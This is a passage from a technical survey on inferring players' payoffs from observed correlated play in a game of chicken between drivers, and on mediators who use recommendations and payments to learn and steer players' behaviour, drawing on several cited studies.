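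## Estimating payoffs from recorded correlated play

An observer often wants one set of payoffs rather than a range. For example, a traffic engineer with a record of who yielded and who dared needs specific payoffs for her model of the new junction. Estimation algorithms search for payoffs that satisfy the obedience constraints, or nearly satisfy them, and use a further rule to select one set.

### Payoffs as weighted features

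Most of these methods describe each outcome by its features, which are measurable quantities such as time or fuel. A player's payoff is a weighted sum of the features, and the observer estimates the weights. Suppose the drivers in our game care about minutes spent waiting and about crashes:

| Row's action, Column's action | Minutes Row waits | Crash | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, Y | 0 | no | 7 |
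| Y, Y | 1 | no | 6 |
| Y, D | 5 | no | 2 |
| D, D | 0 | yes | 0 |

Here Row's payoff is 7, minus 1 for each minute she waits and minus 7 if she crashes. The constant 7 has no effect on her choices. If the weights are t for a minute and c for a crash, then g = t and h = c − 5t, so c/t = 5 + 1/r. A driver who obeys the three cards has an r of at most 1, so she minds a crash at least as much as six minutes of waiting (the true figure is seven).

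Features let the observer combine evidence from days that differ. If yielding to a driver who dares delays a driver by m minutes instead of five, a driver who hears Y from the three cards should obey only if c/t is at least m + 1. Suppose she expects the other driver to obey on both days, and she obeys when m is 5.5 but dares when m is 6.5. Then c/t is between 6.5 and 7.5.

The list of features also contains assumptions that the observer cannot test from the record. With the weights above, when Row yields, she is four minutes better off if Column also yields than if Column dares. The observer assumed this benefit when she decided that only waiting and crashes mattered, rather than learning it from the record. She would not notice a missing feature such as the embarrassment in our earlier example.

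### Predicting play without settling the payoffs

In 2011, Waugh and colleagues showed how to predict play without determining the weights. They measure regret as the largest average gain any player could make by always replacing one particular action with another. Because the observer does not know the true weights, they require her prediction to have no more regret than the observed play, whatever the weights are. If the players were close to a correlated equilibrium, the predicted play will be at least as close.

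We can apply this rule to a long record of the three cards, assuming that both drivers have the same g and h. Three choices of payoffs are enough to determine the prediction:

- If g = h = 1, the observed play has no regret. The prediction must have none either, so YY can be no more likely than YD or DY.
- If g = 0 and h = 1, the observed play again has no regret, but any chance of a crash would create some. The prediction must therefore exclude crashes.
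- If g = −1 and h = 0, each driver regrets daring against a driver who yields. The observed regret is 1/3, so neither YD nor DY can have a probability above 1/3.

Only the three-card distribution meets all these conditions. The observer can predict the drivers' behaviour exactly, although their r could still be anything from 0 to 1.

In other cases many distributions pass the test. If Row always yields and Column always dares, the reverse pattern also passes, as does any lottery between the two. Waugh and colleagues then choose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which spreads probability most evenly. Here that is a fair coin toss between the two patterns, which is a poor prediction for drivers who have never swapped roles. In a longer 2013 version of the work, Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats players as indifferent between equilibria, and they suggest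 also requiring the prediction to preserve each player's average features. Row's average wait would then have to remain five minutes, which restores the observed pattern.

Choosing the distribution with maximum entropy limits how badly a prediction can fail. Researchers commonly score predictions by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Among the distributions that pass the regret test, the one with maximum entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss, provided the true distribution passes too. It also has a convenient form, in which an outcome's predicted probability falls exponentially with a weighted sum of the regrets it would cause. Waugh and colleagues interpret the weights as payoff weights and average them to get a single estimate. Their guarantees cover the regret of the predicted play, but not the accuracy of this estimate.

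### The routing test

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, giving 4⁷ = 16,384 possible outcomes. The features are travel time, distance, fuel used and time spent stopped. The simulated drivers cared mainly about travel time and a little about fuel, and they played an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen to maximise their combined payoff.

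The method came close to its best performance after 16 observations. A simple table of how often each outcome had occurred needed about 10,000 to overtake it. The method needs so few because it only has to estimate the average effect of each switch between routes on each of the four features, rather than the probability of every outcome. Each driver has 12 possible switches, making 84 in all.

The researchers then changed the game and used the old observations to predict play in the new one. They compared their method with logistic regression, which used the same features but did not account for what drivers could gain by switching. A uniform guess had a log loss of about 6.8, and the true distribution had about 2.7, where lower is better.

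| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Maximum entropy with the regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

These predictions are good, but they do not show whether the method recovered the drivers' preferences. Waugh and colleagues knew the true weights but did not report how close the estimates came to them. They also note in the 2013 version that the test violates their assumption about rationality, because the drivers' equilibrium was selected for its high total payoff. Without additional constraints, the method could never learn the pattern exactly, no matter how much data it had.

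The 2013 version adds records of real decisions. In one experiment, groups of four people repeatedly chose whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. With expected payoff as the only feature, the regret method beat logistic regression at every sample size. Adding summaries of recent play improved both methods and narrowed the gap. Logistic regression then did better on small samples. Recent play apparently predicted much of what had looked like strategic reasoning.

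The other records covered six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over fifteen years. In each quarter, a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing. Logistic regression improved on a forecast based only on past frequencies by 2.6 per cent, and adding regret raised the improvement to 6.3 per cent. The methods were about equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, but regret helped to predict which one. Nobody knows the chains' true payoffs, so this test too could measure only the accuracy of the predictions.

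### Choosing among payoffs that fit

If the observer wants payoffs rather than predictions, she can search for them directly using the linear inequalities that obedience implies. This is harder in larger games because there are more unknowns. With twenty drivers and two actions each, a driver's payoff could take a different value at each of 2²⁰ outcomes, more than a million. If the driver's payoff depends only on her own action and those of two neighbours, eight values are enough.

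Kuleshov and Schrijvers study games with compact descriptions of this kind, including games in which drivers share congested roads. They show that an observer who knows the structure can find, in polynomial time, payoffs that explain a correlated equilibrium, so the computing time does not grow exponentially with the size of the game. The equilibrium must also be compactly described, as a mixture of a manageable number of independent distributions. The three-card device is a mixture of three, one for each card. The observer can combine records from several games, such as traffic on days when different roads were closed, by putting all their inequalities into one problem.

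The problem becomes NP-hard if the observer must also work out who affects whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an inverse game. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. Each clause becomes a recorded game with three candidate networks of players. Payoffs that explain all the records exist only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast general method for finding networks and payoffs together would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

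Even when the search is easy, the observer still needs a rule for choosing among the answers. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest preferring few non-zero weights, which are easier to interpret, or weights with high entropy. In chicken these preferences lead to opposite ends of the range. Suppose that t and c cannot be negative and must add up to one. Obedience to the three cards then requires t to be at most 1/7. The rule that prefers few weights sets t to 0, so the driver cares only about crashes and r is 0. The entropy rule makes the weights as equal as it can, with t = 1/7 and c = 6/7, so r is 1. The true weights are 1/8 and 7/8. (Waugh and colleagues maximise the entropy of behaviour, whereas this rule maximises the entropy of the payoff weights.)

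*An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings* (Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues, 2013) also uses a linear programme to find the payoff weights for which recorded play is a correlated equilibrium. The paper applies this method to a simulated game of chicken and then to a mobile fitness game, in which five people weighed their privacy against a reward for burning calories. The aim was to learn how much each person valued privacy relative to the other goals.

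The name "inverse correlated equilibrium" (ICE) refers to two different things, so a good result for one is not evidence for the other. Waugh and colleagues use it for a set of joint distributions, the candidate predictions that pass the regret test, while Ratliff and colleagues use it for a method of finding payoffs.

### Fitting a mixture of five devices

The inequalities treat recorded frequencies as exact. An alternative is to find the payoffs that make the record most probable, but payoffs alone do not determine how often each outcome should occur, because chicken has infinitely many correlated equilibria. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues solve this problem for games with two players and two actions by treating play as a mixture of the five corners of the set of correlated equilibria. The positions of these corners depend on the payoffs, and their algorithm chooses payoff weights and mixture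 weights together to maximise the probability of the record.

Suppose the record contains 100 days each of YY, YD and DY, and no crashes. For any r from 0 to 1, we can reproduce these frequencies by mixing the two pure equilibria with the corner proportional to (1, r, r, 0). At r = 1/2, this corner is the 5.25 device.

| r | Weight on the (1, r, r, 0) corner | Weight on always YD | Weight on always DY | Frequencies of YY, YD, DY |
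|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/3 each |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 each |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 each |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 each |

In general, the weight on the corner is (1 + 2r)/3 and the weight on each pure equilibrium is (1 − r)/3. Every row gives the record the same probability, and no other distribution makes the record more probable. Every value of r from 0 to 1 is therefore a best estimate. A computer will still print a single number, but that number may depend on where the search began.

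More days of the same play would not help identify r, because the algorithm has to estimate four free mixture weights and an r for each driver from a joint distribution with only three free frequencies. Identifying r requires something else, such as the features, a selection rule, or an observer who can change the signals or payments, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

Features that vary from day to day can mislead the observer, even though they seem to offer a solution. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues fit one set of mixture weights to each data set. Suppose that the wait for a driver who dares is five minutes on some days and three on others. With the true payoffs, r is 1/2 on the slow days and 1/4 on the quick ones. If the mixture weights stayed at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, both drivers would yield on 1/3 of slow days and 4/9 of quick days. But if the mediator uses the same three cards every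 day, both drivers yield on 1/3 of slow days and 1/3 of quick days. With fixed mixture weights, the algorithm can match this exactly only if r does not depend on the wait, so it would push the weight on waiting towards zero. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the drivers hardly mind waiting.

### The logit alternative

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also consider drivers who have no device and respond imperfectly to each other's last action. In this logit model, a driver chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × payoff), where the payoff is calculated as if the other driver will repeat his last action. If λ is 0, she chooses at random, and as λ grows, her probability of choosing the best reply approaches 1. With our payoffs and λ = 1, Row yields with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, after Column has yielded, and with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, after he has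 dared. If both drivers follow this rule, each yields about 54.6 per cent of the time in the long run.

The model cannot reproduce the correlation that a device creates. Both drivers move at once, so Row's next action depends only on Column's last one, and Column's next action depends only on Row's. If their last actions were independent, their next ones will be too. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues show that play approaches the same long-run distribution wherever it starts, and that the drivers' actions are independent in this distribution. The model fits the three-card record best when it matches each driver's yielding frequency of 2/3, which implies a crash one day in nine. A record of 90 days split evenly between YY, YD and DY is more than six million times as probable under the three-card distribution as under this best fit.

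Independence also leaves the logit model with less information about payoffs, because its long-run distribution contains only one number for each driver, the frequency of yielding. Two drivers with λ = 1, g = 0.153 and h = 0.612 would also yield about 54.6 per cent of the time, although their r is 1/4 rather than 1/2. Because λ multiplies the payoffs, the observer also cannot tell a more careful driver from one with more at stake unless she fixes the scale in some other way.

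The estimator treats the record as independent draws from the long-run distribution, so it ignores the order of events, which would help to estimate r. If the logit model is correct, the odds that Row dares after Column has yielded are exp(λg), the odds that she yields after he has dared are exp(λh), and the ratio of their logarithms is r.

### Four tests on simulated drivers

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared the two methods with the linear programme of Ratliff and colleagues. The first test was a game of chicken in which one player's true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's were 0.4 and 0.6. The second used the traffic simulator SUMO to model two cars approaching an uncontrolled junction, where each either waited or went. Its features included the time each car needed to reach the junction and the risk of a near miss. In both tests, the data came from the correlated equilibrium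 with the highest entropy. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights.

| Test | Observations | Mixture of corners | Logit | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 500 | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| Chicken | 1,000 | 0.114 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| Chicken | 2,000 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Traffic | 500 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.111 |
| Traffic | 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| Traffic | 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.111 |

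The mixture did best overall. In the chicken test, however, setting every weight to 0.5 without using the data would have given an average error of 0.15, and the mixture and the linear programme were only slightly better than that after 500 observations. The logit method was far worse at 1,000 observations, when its estimate of λ jumped from 0.5 to 2. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the error to the higher λ, which makes the model more sensitive to sampling noise.

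The traffic errors look much smaller, partly because most of the true weights were zero or close to it. Each driver had eight weights, one of which was 0.90 for the first driver and 0.94 for the second. An observer who put a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest would have had an average error of 0.02, almost as low as the mixture's. The mixture did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, at 0.022 against 0.035. It clearly identified the feature that mattered most, but these figures give little evidence of whether it could measure the minor ones.

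The maximum-entropy equilibrium also gives more informative data than many real devices would. In our game, it gives YY, YD, DY and DD probabilities of about 0.258, 0.297, 0.297 and 0.148. The obedience bounds then place r between 0.5 and 1.15, compared with 0 to 1 for the three cards. But every r in that range fits a perfect record equally well.

In the third test, a device privately recommended actions to the simulated drivers, who always followed them. With 500 observations, the mixture predicted 86.4 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 41.8 per cent for the linear programme. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues did not test the logit method here. They say the mixture also had the lowest parameter error, but give no figures.

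An observer can predict actions accurately without recovering payoffs. With the three cards, an observer who always predicts that a driver will yield is right two times in three, whatever r is. If she can see the recommendations and predicts that drivers will follow them, she is always right, but she still knows only that r is between 0 and 1. The fitted mixture in the third test put all its weight on a single corner, but this does not show that it identified the device and hence the payoffs. A record of the 5.25 device fits r = 1/2 with all the weight on one corner, and fits r = 1/10 just as well with a weight of 0.6 on the corresponding corner and 0.2 on each pure equilibrium.

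In the fourth test, the simulated drivers acted independently, without a device, and their behaviour did not have to match any equilibrium. The two methods based on correlated equilibrium no longer fitted the data well, so Aguirre Salazar and colleagues concentrated on the logit method. It predicted 72.6 per cent of actions correctly both with λ fixed at 1 and with a separate λ estimated for each driver, although the second version matched the joint frequencies better. The identical scores are another sign that accuracy is a weak test of what drives behaviour.

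An observer who does not know whether a device is present could first compare the joint frequencies with those expected under independence. If YD and DY are clearly more common than independence predicts, the logit model is wrong, whatever its accuracy. If the actions look independent, the mixture has little advantage.

### Records that fit no payoffs exactly

In real records, sampling errors and mistakes may leave no payoffs that satisfy every constraint. Feik and colleagues propose choosing the payoffs that minimise the total amount players could have gained by deviating from the observed play. This measure is convex, so any local minimum the search finds is also a global minimum. In their simulations of competing firms, the method remained accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while methods based on a different measure of error produced degenerate estimates.

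Feik and colleagues work with strategies rather than recommendations, but we can apply their idea to the earlier 90-day record, which no positive r could fit. That record has 42 days of YY, 19 each of YD and DY, and 10 of DD. With h set to 1, the total she could have gained by changing her response to each recommendation is smallest at r = 19/42, or about 0.45. This is close to the true value of 1/2, so the measure can be used on a noisy record. For the three-card record, however, the total is zero at every r from 0 to 1, so we can't use it to choose among those values.

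*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* treats the search for payoffs as a game between two sides. One side picks payoffs that bring the observed play as close to equilibrium as possible, and the other picks the deviations that would gain the players most. The method runs in polynomial time for a large class of games, and the paper says it extends to correlated equilibrium. The paper also considers a version that looks for both payoffs and an equilibrium that would reproduce the record on average. For the three cards, each row of the mixture table above solves this version.

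### Games that continue over time

If today's actions affect tomorrow's game, a driver may obey a recommendation partly because of tomorrow's payoffs. Suppose a crash closes the junction for all of the next day, so that each driver loses the 5 she would expect from the three cards, and that she values tomorrow's payoffs at nine-tenths of today's. Yielding to a driver who dares then saves her 2 today and 5 tomorrow, which she values at 4.5. Her behaviour will reflect an h of 6.5 and an r of about 0.15, although r is 1/2 for today's payoffs alone.

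*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) handles this by applying the obedience constraints to the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. If the observer knows how actions lead from one situation to the next and how players behave in each, the constraints are still linear in the immediate payoffs. She can therefore use linear programming, but must still choose among the payoffs that satisfy the constraints.

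Their selection rule assumes that the players have reached the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The algorithm searches for payoffs that make the observed play valuable and leave little room for the players to do better by cooperating fully for one step. The first criterion is necessary because payoffs of zero would satisfy the second perfectly. The observer can also add what she knows about the payoffs, for example that most of them are zero. This rule resembles the earlier assumption that a mediator has chosen the best device, and it can go wrong in the same way.

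Lin and colleagues tested the method on two small grids, where two players moved one square at a time towards their goals and earned 1 for arriving. They rescaled the estimated payoffs to run from 0 to 1, then measured the error in each grid.

| Method | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium with the highest total | 0.0013 | almost 0 |
| Nash equilibrium, inferred one player at a time | 0.089 | 0.083 |
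| Other player treated as part of the surroundings | 0.287 | 0.311 |

Unlike the routing test and the test with private recommendations, this test measures payoffs directly, and it shows how much an observer can lose by ignoring the other player's incentives. But Lin and colleagues gave the algorithm the players' exact strategies, the rules of movement and the correct assumption about which equilibrium they were playing. They also assumed that payoffs depended mainly on reaching home. An observer at a junction would have to estimate or guess all of these. The selection rule would also be wrong if the mediator cared more about avoiding crashes than about the drivers' total payoff.

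## Learning payoffs by varying recommendations and payments

A mediator who wants to know the drivers' payoffs can change the cards in the hat and see when a driver stops following them. An observer who only keeps records can't do this, because the mediator chooses the device.

### Searching for the point of refusal

To find Row's r, the mediator fills the hat with cards that all tell Row to yield, and varies the share, q, that also tell Column to yield. If Row expects Column to obey, she does best to obey when r ≤ (1 − q)/q. The mediator tries q = 1/2 and then q = 3/4. From then on, the mediator tries the midpoint between the highest q at which Row has obeyed and the lowest at which Row has refused.

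| Share of YY cards (q) | Obeying is best if r is at most | What Row does | Range for r so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | yields | 0 to 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | dares | 1/3 to 1 |
| 5/8 | 3/5 | yields | 1/3 to 3/5 |
| 11/16 | 5/11 | dares | 5/11 to 3/5 |

The mediator learns no more from the first hat than from the three cards, but four hats narrow the range for r to between 0.45 and 0.6, and ten more would narrow it to within 0.0002. The refusals make this possible, because obedience to "yield" gives only an upper bound on r. In a correlated equilibrium nobody has a reason to refuse, so a mediator who wants to learn quickly has to use devices that are not equilibria.

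The search works only if Row faces a trade-off. A hurried driver with g = 3 and h = −1 would dare at every q, so the mediator would learn the signs of g and h but nothing about their relative size.

### Two kinds of response

Alanqary and colleagues extend this search to any number of players and actions. In each round, the mediator announces a distribution, draws a joint action from it and privately tells each player their own part of that action. She then sees the players' actions but not their payoffs. The players base their beliefs about each other on the announced distribution, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

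The paper compares two assumptions about how players choose. Under best response, a player takes the action with the highest expected payoff and picks at random if several are tied. Under quantal response, she may choose any action at least as good as the recommended one. Because the mediator does not know how strongly gains affect the player's choice, she considers only whether the player ever makes each switch, not how often.

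In chicken a driver has only one alternative to each recommendation, so both assumptions lead the mediator to the same switching point, but she needs more observations under the second. Under that assumption, a driver who would gain by daring disobeys at least half the time, so if a driver obeys seven times in a row, the mediator can be 99 per cent confident that the driver would not gain by daring.

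The two assumptions have different consequences when there are three actions. Suppose drivers can also edge forward, and two drivers differ only in their payoffs from daring.

| Driver's action | If the other yields | If the other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6 | 2 |
| Edge forward | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Dare (first driver) | 7 | 0 |
| Dare (second driver) | 7.5 | −1.5 |

For both drivers, yielding is best when q is below 1/2, edging forward is best between 1/2 and 3/4, and daring is best above 3/4. If they always choose best replies, we cannot use any device to tell them apart. The difference would matter if the authorities banned edging forward, because the first driver would then dare whenever q was above 2/3, and the second only when it was above 7/10.

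The difference is observable under quantal response. Suppose q is 0.68 and the mediator tells each driver to yield. Edging forward is best for both, but the first driver also prefers daring to yielding, so she sometimes dares, while the second never does. The mediator can therefore find the value of q at which daring becomes better than yielding, even though neither is the best action there.

This extra comparison fixes the payoffs. The first driver's switching points imply that moving from yielding to edging forward risks as much as it might gain, moving from edging forward to daring risks three times what it might gain, and moving directly from yielding to daring risks twice what it might gain. If the first move might gain a and the second b, the direct move might gain a + b and risk a + 3b. That risk is twice the gain only if a = b. Each player's payoffs still have one unknown scale and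 unknown terms that depend only on what others do, which never affect the player's choices. Alanqary and colleagues prove that this argument works in almost every game without weakly dominated actions.

Less rational players reveal more because they sometimes take second-best actions, which very careful players almost never do. In the example, the first driver dares about one time in three if the log-odds of a switch equal the gain in payoff, but less than once in a million draws if they equal a hundred times the gain. The paper's bound on the number of draws needed to test one device therefore grows exponentially with the players' sensitivity to gains.

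### The geometry of best replies

Alanqary and colleagues also describe exactly which games best responses cannot distinguish. If each action is plotted as a point, with its payoff against a yielding driver on the horizontal axis and against a daring one on the vertical axis, the first driver's actions are at (6, 2), (6.5, 1.5) and (7, 0). Each belief q corresponds to a direction, and the best reply is the point furthest in that direction. The switching points depend on the slopes of the lines joining neighbouring points, which are −1 and −3, but not on the lines' lengths. The second driver's last line has the same slope as the first driver's but is twice as long.

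When the other players have more possible combinations of actions, the plot has more dimensions and the points form the corners of a solid. Each corner has a cone of directions in which it is the furthest point. Two games have the same best responses when these cones match in every direction that could represent a belief. The cones may differ in directions with negative components without affecting behaviour, because probabilities cannot be negative. The proof removes those directions by extending each solid without limit towards lower payoffs, then compares the cones of the extended solids.

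### The number of devices

The search is fast because it halves the range each time. With n players, at most m actions each and M joint actions, Alanqary and colleagues' method needs a number of devices proportional to nmM log(1/ε) to find the relative payoff differences to within about ε. Each tenfold improvement in precision therefore adds the same number of devices. The size of the game is a bigger obstacle, since nmM is already 458,752 for the seven drivers with four routes each in the earlier routing test.

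A mediator needs less information if her main aim is for people to follow her recommendations. In the paper's second algorithm, she keeps a set of payoffs consistent with what she has seen, takes a point near its centre as her guess, and uses a correlated equilibrium for that guess. She continues until someone deviates, which shows that her guess was wrong, and then discards the payoffs that the deviation contradicts. The algorithm works under both kinds of response. Over T rounds, players' total expected gain from their deviations grows only in proportion to nM log T.

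A mediator can make good recommendations without a good estimate of the drivers' payoffs. Suppose both drivers have an r of 0.6, and the mediator knows only that it is between 0 and 1. She guesses 1/2 and uses the 5.25 device, and a driver who hears Y dares. She then guesses 3/4 and draws YY, YD and DY with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Both drivers obey from then on, so she never finds out that r is 0.6 or that she could recommend mutual yielding more often. A mediator who knew that the game was chicken could avoid all refusals by using the fair coin every day, but she would learn nothing about r.

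### What the drivers believe during a test

The search assumes that Row expects Column to follow the device even when he has no reason to. With the hat of eleven YY cards and five YD cards, for example, Row's recommendation is always to yield. If Column expects her to obey, he does best to dare whatever his own recommendation is. If Row works this out, she expects him to dare, so she yields. She would do the same with every hat in the search, and the mediator would conclude that r was close to 0.

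The mediator can partly fix this by adding 25 DY cards. When Column hears Y, he now thinks Row will yield with probability 11/36, so he prefers to yield. When Row hears Y, he still thinks Column will yield with probability 11/16. But Column must also be willing to dare when he hears D, and when r is 1/2 he is willing only if he thinks Row obeys "yield" at least two-thirds of the time. He may not believe this, since the mediator is running the test because Row might refuse.

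The worry is realistic, since Duffy and Feltovich's participants did not reliably follow recommendations from the "very good" device, which was not an equilibrium. Using computer opponents that always follow recommendations, as Cason and Sharma did, would remove the worry.

Mistakes cause a different problem. Alanqary and colleagues assume that players never switch to a worse action, on the grounds that a recommendation serves as a reference point and players consider only improvements on it. A single refusal therefore counts as proof that the other action is no worse. Suppose Row's r is 1/2 and Row refuses by mistake when q is 5/8. The mediator concludes that r is at least 3/5 and then tests only lower values of q. Row obeys every time, and the estimate settles at 3/5. If Row makes such a mistake one time in twenty, there is about a 30 per cent chance of at least one mistake over seven draws.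 In chicken the mediator could instead use Row's most frequent choice at each q, which would require more draws but would tolerate occasional errors.

Row might also dislike disobeying for its own sake. If guilt lowers her payoff by 1/4 when she refuses, she keeps yielding until q reaches 3/4, and the mediator wrongly infers an r of 1/3. The mediator can detect this with a second search in which every card tells Row to dare. Row then keeps daring until q falls to 7/12, whereas without guilt both searches would end at the same q. The midpoint of 7/12 and 3/4 is 2/3, which gives the correct r of 1/2.

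### Measuring payoffs in money

Recommendations alone cannot show whether g is 1 and h is 2 or g is 10 and h is 20, but payments can. If Column is certain to yield and the mediator offers Row money to yield too, Row accepts once the offer exceeds g. If Column is certain to dare and the mediator offers Row money to dare too, Row accepts once the offer exceeds h. By varying the offers, the mediator can measure both g and h in dollars.

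This works if money adds to the payoffs, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and describes it as standard in econometrics. The assumption fails for the risk-averse driver from earlier, whose payoffs in the table are dollars and whose utility from x dollars is ln(1 + x). She would accept $1 to yield to a driver who yields and $2 to dare against one who dares, which suggests that r is 1/2. But when she is uncertain what Column will do, she behaves as if r were about 0.12. From the payments, the mediator would expect her to refuse "yield" at q = 3/4, but she would obey. A mediator who used both payments and recommendations could notice the contradiction.

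Even when the assumption holds, a dollar may mean more to one driver than to another, so the estimates do not show which driver wants to win more.

### A game between payments and a learner

Zhang and colleagues use payments to study players who may not know their own payoffs at first. They assume only that each player's average regret shrinks over time. An ordinary search can fail with such players because their choices depend on past payments. Suppose a player has so far earned 50 more than she would have by always playing any single action, and a bad choice loses her at most 1 a round. She could ignore the mediator's offers for the next 50 rounds and still have no regret.

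The paper solves this by treating the payments as moves in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Column always yields, and the mediator promises Row one amount for yielding and another for daring, which together add up to 2. The mediator tries to minimize Row's total, and Row tries to maximize it. If the mediator promises 1.5 for yielding and 0.5 for daring, Row gets 7.5 either way. With any other split, one of the actions gives her more than 7.5. The mediator's best split therefore cancels out Row's preference, and the difference between the two promises equals g.

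The mediator can find this split without knowing Row's payoffs. She starts by promising 1 for each action. After every round, she moves a little money from the action Row took to the other. At first Row dares, so the promise for yielding rises. Once it passes 1.5, Row has a reason to yield, and she starts to move the money back. Row may respond slowly or erratically, but when both sides of a zero-sum game have vanishing regret, their average play approaches equilibrium. The average promises therefore approach 1.5 for yielding and 0.5 for daring. If Column always dares, they approach 0 for yielding and 2 for daring, and the difference is h.

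To learn about Row, the mediator has to keep Column's behaviour fixed. She pays Column enough to make the action she wants better for him than the alternative, whatever Row does. In our game a payment of 3 is enough for either action. The payment also resolves the earlier doubt about Column, because it gives him a good reason to obey.

With several players, the method needs signals as well as payments. While the mediator is studying Row, Column may do much better than any single action would have done. He could then ignore her offers when she later studies him and still have little regret overall. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each player one signal for every action the mediator may want from them and a special signal for when she is studying their payoffs. They assume that players have little regret under each signal taken separately, so good results under one signal cannot offset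 bad choices under another. Whether payments alone would be enough is an open question.

### The cost of learning from learners

The method learns all the payoff differences to within ε in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game and proportional to 1/ε². Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better, for two reasons. In each round the mediator may see only one joint action, which carries limited information, and a large game has many payoffs to learn. Players can also act on slightly false payoffs without exceeding the regret they are allowed. If total regret over T rounds can be as high as C√T, learning the payoffs to within ε takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. With C = 1, that is 2,500 rounds for a precision of 0.01 and 250,000 for 0.001.

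Alanqary and colleagues' method needs far fewer devices for high precision because they assume that players respond correctly to even the smallest gain. But a learner may take a long time to notice a difference of 0.001. In the worst case, the mediator's minimum total payment also grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) returns to searching, but gives the players a new signal, called a context, for each test. It assumes that players learn separately in each context, so earlier payments no longer affect the results. Each step tests two payments. Suppose the mediator knows that g is between 0 and 4 and offers Row a payment of 1 for yielding in one context and 3 in another. Since g is exactly 1, Row is indifferent at the lower payment and may do anything. At the higher payment she yields at least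 three-quarters of the time, which shows that g is at most slightly above 3. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one must produce a clear result. In a game with several players, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to M, more slowly than in Zhang and colleagues' bound, and is still proportional to 1/ε².

### Games played in sequence

Yorulmaz and Başar's main advance concerns games in which players move in turn and the mediator sees only the path of play. Suppose Row reaches the junction first and Column sees what Row does. If Row always dares, the mediator never learns how Column would respond if Row waited. The mediator can pay Row to wait, but then cannot see how Column would have responded if Row had dared. Row's regret depends on that unseen response, so the mediator cannot work out the regret from the path alone.

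Part of the solution is to promise the player under study a large payment if another player visibly departs from the plan. This prevents unexpected behaviour on an unseen path from making her alternatives look worse than the mediator assumes. The mediator learns how much better one action is than another at each decision, given how the others are supposed to play afterwards. These differences are enough to check whether players would follow recommendations throughout the game, but they do not reveal the payoff at every ending.

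The bound on the number of rounds grows quickly when decisions are rare. It is proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the lowest probability of reaching any of the decisions being studied. If drivers face a certain decision only on icy days, and one day in fifty is icy, the bound is 2,500 times what it would be for a decision they faced every day. The assumption of separate learning is also strong, because a person who has just received several generous offers may well hold out for another, whatever the signal. Yorulmaz and Başar aim to weaken this assumption in future work.

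### From learning to steering

A mediator who knows how much she must pay to change the drivers' behaviour can use the same payments to get the outcome she wants. In Zhang and colleagues' steering method, she first learns the payoffs, then chooses the recommendations and payments that give her the most after costs, adding a small bonus to allow for errors in her estimates. She also promises a larger sum to any driver who obeys when another does not. This protects a driver who doubts that the others will obey, and it costs her nothing once everyone does.

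Suppose the mediator wants to maximise the drivers' combined payoff from the original game, minus what she pays them. She could have both yield every day by paying each of them 1, for a net of 12 − 2 = 10. The 5.25 device gives 10.5 without payments, so she should use that. If each day of mutual yielding were worth 2 more to her, paying would give her 12 and the device only 11.5.

The second case needs permanent payments because mutual yielding every day is not a correlated equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) likewise proves that in some games signals cannot produce the desired outcome, even when combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero. When the target is already an equilibrium, temporary payments can be enough. Yorulmaz and Başar's algorithm learns and steers at the same time, and over T rounds its average payments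 shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8). That is slow, since a million times as many rounds would reduce the bound only by a factor of about 5.6. They tested it on simulated players who did best if both hunted a stag but could hunt hares more safely. The players soon followed the recommendations, but the mediator took longer to learn that she should always recommend the stag.

These methods don't require the mediator to share the drivers' goals. If she is spending her own money, she has a strong incentive to find the smallest payment each driver will accept.

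### Players who hide their preferences

A driver who knows this has a reason to mislead the mediator. Suppose the mediator spends ten days offering Row 1.5 to yield when the other driver also yields, and will afterwards pay her the least she seems willing to accept. Row's g is 1, but she acts as if it were 1.8. By refusing 1.5, she gives up 0.5 a day, or 5 over the ten days. She is then paid 1.8 a day instead of about 1, so she recovers the loss within a week.

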